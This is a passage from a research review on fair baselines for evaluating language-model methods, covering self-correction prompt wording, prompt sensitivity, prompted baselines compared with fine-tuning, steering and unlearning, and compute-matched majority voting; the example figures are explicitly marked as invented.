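Huang and colleagues' negative results drew the opposite complaint, that their own revision prompts were badly worded. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) objected to telling the model to review its previous answer and "find problems" with it, then to improve the answer based on those problems. A model that follows the first instruction may report a problem where none exists, which could explain why GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half.

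Liu and colleagues kept Huang and colleagues' prompt for the first answer and compared three sets of revision prompts. The first was the original "find problems" set, and the second had the model check whether its answer was correct or incorrect. The third, neutral set had the model verify whether its response was the most appropriate one and then answer the original question again. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most likely next token. The table gives average accuracy over their six benchmarks.

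| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84% | 69.07% | 73.50% | 75.93% |
| GPT-4 | 89.09% | 80.52% | 86.66% | 89.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15% | 55.97% | 55.75% | 56.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79% | 62.10% | 71.78% | 74.76% |

For three of the four models, revision looks either harmful or slightly helpful depending on the wording. A researcher could therefore make self-correction fail with a leading prompt, just as a vague first prompt could make it succeed.

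Huang and colleagues also tried milder wording. When they told GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K score went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. With the default feedback prompt, it dropped to 88.0% after one round. Llama 2's score fell with every prompt they tried.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With neutral wording, the average gains in Liu and colleagues' table are between 0.6 and 1.1 points. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer among 1,221 questions. The procedure takes three calls instead of one, and Liu and colleagues liken its benefit to that of other prompting techniques. They tried three sets of revision prompts but only one prompt for the first answer, so they still put more effort into revision. Their results show that a fair prompt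 removes most of the harm, but provide only weak evidence that revision is worth using on these tasks.

### What newer models do

Stav and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with five newer models. To address Kamoi and colleagues' criticism, they checked that their revision prompts did not add task information, hidden labels or new constraints. Revision helped most on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Both models did slightly worse after revision on BBEH's multiple-choice questions.

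The prompts in the appendix show that matching task information may not be enough. For BBEH, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and requires an exact short answer or a single letter. The revision prompt is similar but adds that the model may think step by step. The revised answer may therefore be better because the model was explicitly allowed to reason. For the puzzles, only the revision prompt includes instructions to check the conditions one by one.

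Stav and colleagues' prompts for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are better matched because both stages include an instruction to reason step by step. All five models improved on this benchmark, by 1.2 to 7 points, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. These results are still better evidence for revision than the larger gains on BBEH. The study has no self-consistency baseline, so it can't show whether revision is a good use of the extra calls. It also leaves out open-ended writing, the format closest to most alignment tasks.

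Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes open-ended writing, where unaided revision changed the models' pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports that models trained to reason before answering take much longer and gain little from further correction, perhaps because they have already revised their work.

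Poor results in mathematics may not carry over to safety or style. Huang and colleagues note that a model may be able to recognise an inappropriate answer even when it can't find an error in its own reasoning. An alignment experiment therefore needs its own test of revision, with the rules in the prompt from the start.

### A debiasing instruction switched on and off

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) ran such a test in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*. They used 2,118 questions from BBQ, the social-bias benchmark on which Reflect-Reasoning did badly, and kept only scenarios that don't contain enough information to settle the answer, so the right response is always "unknown". They ran every method with and without a debiasing instruction, which told the model to give an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes.

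| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with instruction | Self-correction | Self-correction with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7% | 65.3% | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 92.1% |

If only the self-correction method had received the instruction, its reported gains over a direct answer would have been 14.4, 8.9 and 7.9 points. When both methods receive it, the differences are −3.2, 1.1 and 2.7 points, and the direct answer becomes the better method for GPT-3.5.

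With the instruction, GPT-3.5's step-by-step draft scored 58.7%, and self-correction raised this to 62.1%. The result was still below the direct answer because the draft had started further behind. When a separate copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback without sharing the conversation, accuracy reached 66.9%, slightly above the direct answer.

Even this careful design does not fully match the information in the prompts. The feedback prompt includes three worked examples and three criteria, one of which concerns social stereotypes. The direct-answer prompt includes neither, so self-correction "without the instruction" still receives some guidance about bias. Because the test includes only unanswerable questions, a model could also score 100% by always replying "unknown".

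Much of the effect of this kind of revision may come from the instruction. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the stable results of repeated self-correction to concepts that the revision instruction activates in the model. If that is right, a baseline that states the same concepts before the first answer is especially important for moral and social tasks.

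### Identical prompts or each method's best prompt

Once every method has the same information, researchers still have to choose the wording. One norm is to use identical wording for all methods, which takes little effort, is easy to check, and prevents a researcher from polishing one prompt more than another. The designers of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from Stanford, had another reason. They hoped simple prompts would steer developers towards models that don't need "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*).

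The other norm is to give each method its own best prompt, chosen with equal effort. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that this suits a company choosing a model for a particular application. The company will adapt its prompt to whichever model it buys, so a score from a generic prompt doesn't measure the performance it will get.

Choosing between a shared prompt and one optimized for each model often changes the result. Sadjoli and colleagues ranked five models on eight tasks, first with a shared prompt and then after running the same automatic prompt optimizer for each model. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.23, so only about six of every ten pairs of models kept their order. Tau was −0.40 on the task closest to an alignment task,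 in which the model answered customers' questions as a consultant. They did not repeat the optimization, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Rankings changed on five of the benchmarks when each model used its best method instead of the standard prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about 3 points. Aali and colleagues also picked the best method by its score on the test questions, which tends to favour lucky results. The effect was larger on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. A better prompt raised the score of one small model, Qwen3 4B, from 65.4%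 to 78.8%, an increase larger than the gains reported for many alignment methods.

The best-prompt norm fails if only one method gets a carefully tuned prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates this with embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts changed the rankings. When the others had their worst prompts, any model in the study could come first. Researchers who propose a new method often create a similar imbalance by spending months on its prompt and an afternoon on the baseline's.

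Using the same prompt for every method can still favour the new method if the prompt was developed for it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) includes 49 trials in which a prompt optimized for one model was used with another. Average accuracy rose in 31 trials, fell in 16 and did not change in two. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares 58 prompts on six models and finds that, for most pairs of models, how well a prompt works on one only weakly predicts how well it works on the other.

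### How much the prompt can move a score

The danger is greatest when the new model was trained on the prompt's format and the baseline was not. Many trained methods expect a particular layout, such as a numbered constitution followed by headings for the draft and critique. They may also use a new chat template, the set of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply.

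*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to follow instructions do worse with valid phrasings absent from their training. In one study it cites, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured which kinds of prompt change matter when the task stays the same, such as paraphrasing the question or adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around it. The table gives the largest loss from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

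| Model | Paraphrasing | Extra characters around the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 points | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 points | 21.6 points |

Except for GPT-5, these models lost less performance from new wording than from odd formatting, and the two 8B models had the largest drops. This is a concern for alignment research, which often uses models of about this size. Adding extra characters differs from changing the chat template, so the figures can't show how much a template change would lower performance, but they make a sizeable loss plausible.

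A single change of this kind altered the ranking of models in 63% of Romanou and colleagues' cases, but that count includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, measured the size of the effect using three prompt wordings and 15 models. The typical effect of the prompt was about 14% of the spread between models. Models in the middle of the table often changed places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. Changes of wording are therefore unlikely to erase a large lead over a baseline, but they could erase a lead of a few points.

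Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. A program that expects "B" may reject the correct answer if it is written as "the second option". *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared rigid scoring with an LLM judge that had the correct answer. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring did not remove all of the sensitivity.

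An alignment judge usually has no correct answer to compare responses against, and its prompt can affect the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rephrasing the prompts in judge-based evaluation can reverse the ranking of models. On one question-answering task, the phrasing determined which of two models ranked first. Researchers who replace rigid scoring with a judge should therefore also test more than one version of the judge's prompt.

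### Testing both norms on an unfamiliar prompt

The bank can compare the two norms by running its old model and the supplier's model with two layouts of the same twelve rules. The supplier trained its model on one layout, and the bank wrote the other for its existing assistant. Neither model revises its answers. The scores are invented and give the percentage of answers that comply with the rules.

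| Model | Bank's layout | Supplier's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 64% |
| Supplier's model | 69% | 74% |

The new training appears to raise the score by 10 points when both models use the supplier's layout, and to lower it by 1 point when both use the bank's. Each comparison uses identical prompts but penalises one model for an unfamiliar format. When each model uses the layout that suits it, the difference is 4 points, which is the most useful figure for a bank that can choose its own layout.

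The best-prompt norm therefore handles an untrained baseline better, as long as neither method's best prompt contains information the other lacks. An automatic optimizer may add worked examples or discover a rule that the original task description left out. If it does this for only one method, the comparison has the same fault as the CommonGen-Hard experiment. The bank should fix the rules and examples that both models may use, let each model have its own prompt layout, and choose the layouts using questions that are not in the final test.

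A fair comparison should also give both models the same number of attempts at a better prompt and report that number. This need not be expensive. Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on their most expensive optimization run, and an instruction to reason step by step produced nearly all of the average gain without any search. Publishing the full table of models and prompts also lets readers see whether the advantage remains when the format changes. If it disappears, the training may have taught the model to use a particular layout instead of making it more likely to follow the rules.

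The same requirement of equal effort applies when the baseline is a prompted model and the new method is a trained one. The section "The prompted model as a baseline for training and steering" discusses this comparison.

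## The prompted model as a baseline for training and steering

Changing a model's weights requires training data, computation and access to those weights. Steering requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, because it edits them. Prompting the unchanged model requires none of this. If a prompt produces the same behaviour, the training or steering has added nothing to that behaviour, though it may have other advantages. Without this comparison, a method can also get credit for something the model could already do. In January, for example, Bell and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with a baseline that had no constitution in its prompt.

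### When a prompt can replace training

Some instructions are too long for a prompt. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is about 34,000 tokens long. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) cut it to about 7,700 tokens before using it as a system prompt, so the prompted baseline had less information than the full document.

A prompt also adds a cost to every call, while training is mostly a single expense. If training costs T, the prompt has p tokens and each input token costs c, training becomes cheaper after

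N = T / (p × c)

calls. Suppose that training costs $5,000 and a million input tokens cost $0.10. With the 7,700-token summary, training pays for itself after about 6.5 million calls. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which told a model to work a given topic into its answers, averaged 93 tokens. At that length it would take about 540 million calls. Cost is therefore a good reason to reject a long constitution as a baseline, but seldom a good reason to reject a short instruction.

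A system prompt offers little protection if the user can override it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can delete the prompt, and users of a hosted model may get it to ignore its instructions. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three small models to adopt 11 personas and found that the trained personas withstood hostile prompts better than personas created by system prompts or steering. In the first stage of training, the preferred answers came from GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model with the persona's description in its system prompt. The small models wrote the rejected answers and the training text for the second stage. The prompted baseline had no larger teacher, so the result is better evidence for the whole method, including the teacher, than for training alone.

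### AxBench

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to push its answers towards a chosen trait or topic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to break activations into thousands of features, ideally one per concept. Each feature supplies a possible steering vector.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

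score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer with a zero for any of the three marks scores 0, so a method gains nothing by mentioning the bridge in a garbled answer.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from each of two layers in each model. Every concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The table averages the scores over the two layers.

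| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Weights, through a small trained add-on | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through one trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations, through a vector computed from averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
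| SAE | Activations, through one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting led by a wide margin on the 9-billion-parameter model but only tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. Full fine-tuning was also close on the smaller model, although Wu and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts. The larger model probably follows instructions better, which makes prompting harder to beat as models improve.

Wu and colleagues did not favour prompting when they chose settings. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best strength and tested it on five other instructions. The prompted model got one prompt per concept, which another language model wrote and nobody selected from alternatives. If a steering method loses under these conditions, the effort that went into the prompt does not explain the loss.

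This result is only about controlling the output. AxBench also tests how well methods detect whether a text contains a concept, and there the difference-in-means vector did slightly better than a prompted judge. A method that uses a model's internals can be poor at steering and good at detection, or the reverse.

### How AxBench under-prepared some methods

AxBench put the SAEs at a disadvantage by taking its concepts from automatically generated labels for SAE features. If a label was wrong, the trained methods could still succeed, because they learned from examples written to match the label. The SAE had to steer with the mislabelled feature, so it pushed the model towards something other than the concept the judge was looking for. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained part of the result. They also tried picking the feature that best detected the concept in the training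 examples, but this did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied with a different way of labelling features. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched each feature to the tags users had given the posts. A feature that was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They filtered out rare tags, as well as features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

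With these features and labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, much better than the original result. It still trailed prompting, which also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the automatic labels. The second half of the paper's title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the results don't show this for prompting.

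Better labels are only part of the explanation, because the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with their old labels. The selection procedure also determined which concepts were tested, so the new scores are not directly comparable with AxBench's. The comparison between steering and prompting is more reliable, since both used the same concepts and instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench applied one steering strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

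LoRA, the comparison method in this reply, was probably poorly tuned as well. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a LoRA with a tuned learning rate scored 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original. The rate for each concept was chosen using results from only the other 499. Other differences between the set-ups may account for some of the increase, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on AxBench's finding that prompting beats fine-tuning on small models. A paper can identify one weak baseline but miss another, and later papers then use the weak score as their reference.

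The training objective mattered too. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) narrowed the gap with prompting by replacing plain imitation with a form of preference optimization. The method could also train a model to avoid a concept, and the avoidance withstood user messages that defeated a prompt with the same purpose. This is one of the cases where a prompt is not an adequate substitute.

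By May 2026 a steering method had outscored AxBench's prompts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector acts with equal strength on every token. They trained a method that varies the steering strength from token to token to reproduce a prompted model's activations. Using concepts from one layer, it scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

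This time the prompt may have been the method that got too little tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte reused the prompt scores from January 2025. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reran the prompt baseline on the larger model and got 1.079, so the old figure is reproducible, but a better prompt might score higher. A lead of 0.045 over a single untuned prompt is weak evidence that steering is better. On IFEval's formatting instructions, prompting the larger Gemma model gave 85.7% accuracy, while the best steering method gave 71.9%. Combining the two gave up to 93.1%, so a developer doesn't have to pick one.

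Jørgensen and Hansen raise a different objection, that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't justify excluding prompting when the question is how best to control a model, since the ability to follow instructions already comes with the model. The objection is stronger if the aim is to learn whether a feature represents a concept. Steering is then a causal experiment, and the natural baseline is another direction in the activations.

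### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja tried to test the prompt more fairly. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate roughly 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI system behaves according to Claude's constitution. They trained a small LoRA on this text and another on similar text about careful work, with no ethical content. Subtracting the second LoRA from the first removes effects that come only from the style of the text. They call the result a constitutional adapter and also made a version that edits activations instead of weights.

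They compared the adapters with two system prompts, a short safety instruction and the 7,700-token summary of the constitution. They tried 20 prompts of each kind and found no large differences in safety or unnecessary refusals. The steering baseline was a vector computed from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They tried it at three strengths and kept the one that gave the best protection with an acceptable rate of unnecessary refusals.

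The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the model with no protection. The misuse columns average four single-message tests and two multi-message tests, and every other column comes from one test. The refusal figures are from XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording. The adapter's figures are also averages over three training runs.

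| Protection | Resisting misuse, single message | Resisting misuse, many messages | Avoiding leaks as an office agent | Refusals of harmless requests | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | +22 | +4 | −2 | +5 | −1 |
| Constitution prompt | +23 | +2 | +19 | +8 | −1 |
| Steering vector | +24 | +8 | +31 | +10 | −2 |
| LoRA adapter | +31 | +30 | +37 | +19 | −21 |

On single messages, the prompts gave most of the adapter's protection with far smaller side effects. Over many messages, the adapter was much better and nearly eliminated leaks. It also kept working when long unrelated text preceded the request, while the prompts lost their effect and eventually did worse than no prompt. The comparison had to include both short and long exchanges to show that prompting was useful and that training added substantial protection.

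The adapter's advantage comes with a large loss in coding ability. The unprotected model passed 45.8% of the coding tasks, and the LoRA version lost nearly half of those. The version that edits activations lost only about 8 points and resisted misuse over many messages about as well as the LoRA version. Neither version was safe in those conversations. The LoRA version still failed about two-thirds of the time, compared with almost every time for the unprotected model.

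The prompted baseline could also have been stronger in long conversations. The system prompts appeared only once, at the beginning, and Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that they fail because the model pays less attention to distant text. A developer could repeat a short instruction beside each new message, which adds few tokens. The paper doesn't test this, so it shows that training beats an instruction given once, but not whether training beats a repeated one.

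### Prompts and filters as rivals to unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or information useful for building weapons. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) examined whether a prompt or a filter could match fine-tuning on three standard tests, and found mixed results.

The first test was about the Harry Potter books. Instructing Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known them halved its measured familiarity with the series, but 20 steps of fine-tuning did better. The instruction also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. A prompted baseline therefore needs the same checks for damage as a trained method.

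On TOFU, a test of forgetting fictional authors, the prompt did not change the model's answers. A filter that used GPT-4 to check each answer for the forbidden names blocked 92% to 98% of the questions it should have and let through nearly all the others. A plain search for the names did about as well, because almost every question contains the name of one author. The search was a useful baseline because it showed that a method could pass the test without any unlearning.

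WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so a lower score means better unlearning. Thaker and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B to judge whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam, and their filter triggered a wrong answer when the model's judgment was no. RMU and SSD both change the model's weights, RMU by fine-tuning and SSD by shrinking selected weights directly.

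| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous chemistry | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |

The filter matched SSD on hazardous questions and did far less damage to general knowledge. RMU was much stronger than the filter in biology, but it also cut the score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter left it at 48.2%. These results give good reason to doubt SSD's value on this test, but not RMU's.

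Thaker and colleagues limit their argument to users who reach the model through a company's service and don't try to defeat the safeguards. Under those conditions only the answers matter, and a filter can control them. If the weights become public, anyone can run the model without the filter. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that such methods are practical but leave the knowledge in the model.

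Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the knowledge either. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six common methods and found that changing only the prompt could recover much of the supposedly erased knowledge. A filter can also lower scores on ordinary questions, so showing that a trained method is better than a filter requires testing whether the knowledge can be recovered.

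*ICCU* (2026) still uses these baselines. It compares a newer unlearning method with the 2024 filter and a small trained classifier, and requires them to block the content covered by every deletion request received so far. A long list of requests can make filtering look ineffective if the experimenter picks a weak model to do it. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 7B answered 75% of the permitted questions correctly when it screened for two authors, but only 10% when it screened for ten. GPT-4 showed no such decline, and the classifier's score dipped only when the list reached 20 authors, to 93%.

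## Matching compute

Self-Refine with three rounds of revision calls a model seven times, once for the draft and twice per round for a critique and a rewrite. Any improvement over the draft could come from the critiques or from generating several times as much text. Self-consistency is a simpler way to use extra text to improve accuracy, in this case by taking a vote over seven independent answers. Unless revision beats that vote, we can't credit the gain to the critiques.

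Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simple model in which every attempt at a question has the same chance of being right. With only one possible wrong answer, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time. If that chance drops to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, so voting hurts on questions the model usually gets wrong. On GSM8K the gains outweigh the losses. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% with one attempt and 80.9% with a vote of sixteen.

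### The unit of cost

Giving two methods the same budget requires a unit of measurement, and the choice of unit can change which method appears to use less. Suppose the bank's model has 8 billion parameters and processes 1,500 tokens of rules and question before writing a 400-token answer. The bank could have the model draft, criticise and rewrite its answer, processing all the earlier text again at each call, or it could sample five direct answers after processing the prompt once. This example uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

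| Unit | Critique and revision | Five direct answers | What the unit ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 5 | The length of each call |
| Output tokens | 1,200 | 2,000 | Everything the model reads |
| Total tokens | 6,900 | 3,500 | The higher cost of writing |
| Money | 1.17 cents | 1.15 cents | Differences between providers |
| Floating-point operations | 110 trillion | 56 trillion | Waiting time |
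| Tokens written in sequence (latency) | 1,200 | 400 | The hardware needed to run answers side by side |

Floating-point operations are single steps of arithmetic, and a model needs roughly two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Revision uses fewer calls and output tokens, but sampling uses fewer total tokens, needs less arithmetic and takes less time. Their prices are almost equal. The table doesn't include the resources needed to choose among the five answers.

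Similar reversals occur in published work. Reflect-Reasoning uses fewer total tokens than prompted revision but more output tokens. Mirzaei counted output tokens, then did a recount that included input tokens for best-of-N only. Best-of-N requires the model to reread eight full solutions to choose one, so it used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. On one test, the recount widened best-of-N's deficit against voting from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

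*Adaptive Replay Refinement* shows a clearer reversal. Its method revises a solution until a revision reproduces it exactly, then starts a new solution, and takes a vote at the end. Revision is fast because the model can check a block of unchanged text in one pass instead of rewriting it token by token. With equal floating-point operations on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method matched voting's accuracy with 41% of the sequential passes. On one graphics processor, its median time per question was 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 for voting. With equal latency, accuracy was again the same, but voting used less than half as many floating-point operations.

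The latency result depends on the hardware. The voting baseline was slow because it drew many of its samples one after another. With enough processors, voting is faster than revision, as Mirzaei argues, because a system can draw every sample at once, while each revision step has to wait for the one before. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting calls, input tokens, output tokens and time separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

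### Adding the cost of training

A trained method has already cost something before its first query. Over Q queries its total cost is

C_total = C_train + Q × c

where C_train includes the cost of making the training data and c is the cost of answering one query. As with a long prompt, an untrained rival with a higher cost per query, c_rival, becomes more expensive than the trained method after

Q = C_train / (c_rival − c)

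queries. Suppose that the supplier charges the bank $20,000 for a trained model that answers in one call for 0.3 cents. The bank finds that seven answers from its old model and a vote do equally well for 2.1 cents. The trained model pays for itself after about 1.1 million queries. At 100,000 queries the bank would spend $20,300 on the trained model and $2,100 on sampling. At 10 million it would spend $50,000 and $210,000.

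A trained method that also uses more compute per query than its baseline never reaches a break-even point. Reflect-Reasoning uses more compute than a plain system prompt in both training and inference, so only better answers can justify the extra compute.

By the same arithmetic, a fair untrained baseline may spend c + C_train/Q on each query. In the bank's case, that is 2.3 cents at one million queries, enough for seven direct answers, but 0.5 cents at 10 million, enough for one. Researchers who compare training with extra sampling therefore have to state how many queries they assume. Readers can't infer this number from the size of the test set, because a model tested on 500 questions may go on to answer millions.

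### The equal-cost curve

Voting can use any number of samples, so it has a whole curve of accuracy against cost. Mirzaei built this curve for each model and benchmark and compared every other method with the point on it that cost the same:

1. Draw 16 independent step-by-step solutions to each question, and record the answer and length of each.
2. To simulate a vote of N, pick N of the 16 at random, take the most common answer and add up the tokens in those N solutions. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
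3. Do the same for N = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 to get the curve.
4. Run the method under test and count every token it generates, including critiques and discarded drafts.
5. Read the curve at that cost and subtract the result from the method's accuracy.

The pool makes this affordable, since running the eight votes separately would take 52 solutions per question instead of 16. If the method's cost c falls between two points on the curve, with costs c₁ and c₂ and accuracies a₁ and a₂, the baseline is

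a(c) = a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, so this straight line runs slightly below the true curve and gives the method under test a small advantage.

On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 72.0% and generated 1,784 tokens per question. A single sampled solution averages 297 tokens, so six solutions use about the same number of tokens. A vote over six solutions scored 78.3%, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine.

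Mirzaei estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the set of questions and recomputes the difference. The 95% interval for this row, −11.5 to −1.2 points, excludes zero, but anyone who tests seven methods will probably find one that looks unusual by chance. Mirzaei therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The corrected p-value is 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this row doesn't count as a significant loss.

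### Seven methods on small models

The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It tested all seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons.

Two of the methods use a single call, one with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the other, Plan-and-Solve, with an instruction to plan first. In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and, if it judges the answer wrong, writes a reflection and tries again. Mirzaei also ran a forced version that always retries three times. In debate, three copies of the model read one another's solutions and update their own for two rounds, then vote. In best-of-8, the model generates eight solutions and picks one.

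| Method | Comparisons | Difference from voting at equal cost (points) | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 6 | −1.5 to +5.7 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 4 | −1.7 to +4.9 | 0 |
| Reflexion | 4 | −1.5 to +3.9 | 0 |
| Debate | 4 | −5.6 to −2.3 | 0 |
| Self-Refine | 6 | −6.3 to −3.6 | 3 |
| Forced Reflexion | 6 | −10.1 to −4.2 | 4 |
| Best-of-8, chosen by the model | 6 | −14.1 to −2.4 | 3 |

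In the 36 comparisons with voting, no method was significantly better, 10 results were significantly worse, and 26 were unclear. With a stricter correction for all 36 tests, only two losses remain significant. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8 trailed voting in all 18 of their comparisons, though not always significantly. With 150 questions, the study can usually detect differences of five or six points, so a method with an unclear result could still have a modest benefit.

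In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single step-by-step answer, although it used at least about five times as many tokens. The model may have kept nearly all its answers, or made as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. The match could also come from a scoring fault. Mirzaei found and corrected one such fault, where the analysis program scored best-of-8 by majority vote instead of using the answer the model chose. The study's raw generations are public, so anyone can check.

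### Judging against counting

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test because voting can use the same eight solutions. The two methods then differ only in how they choose among them.

| Model and test | Model chooses | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
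| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

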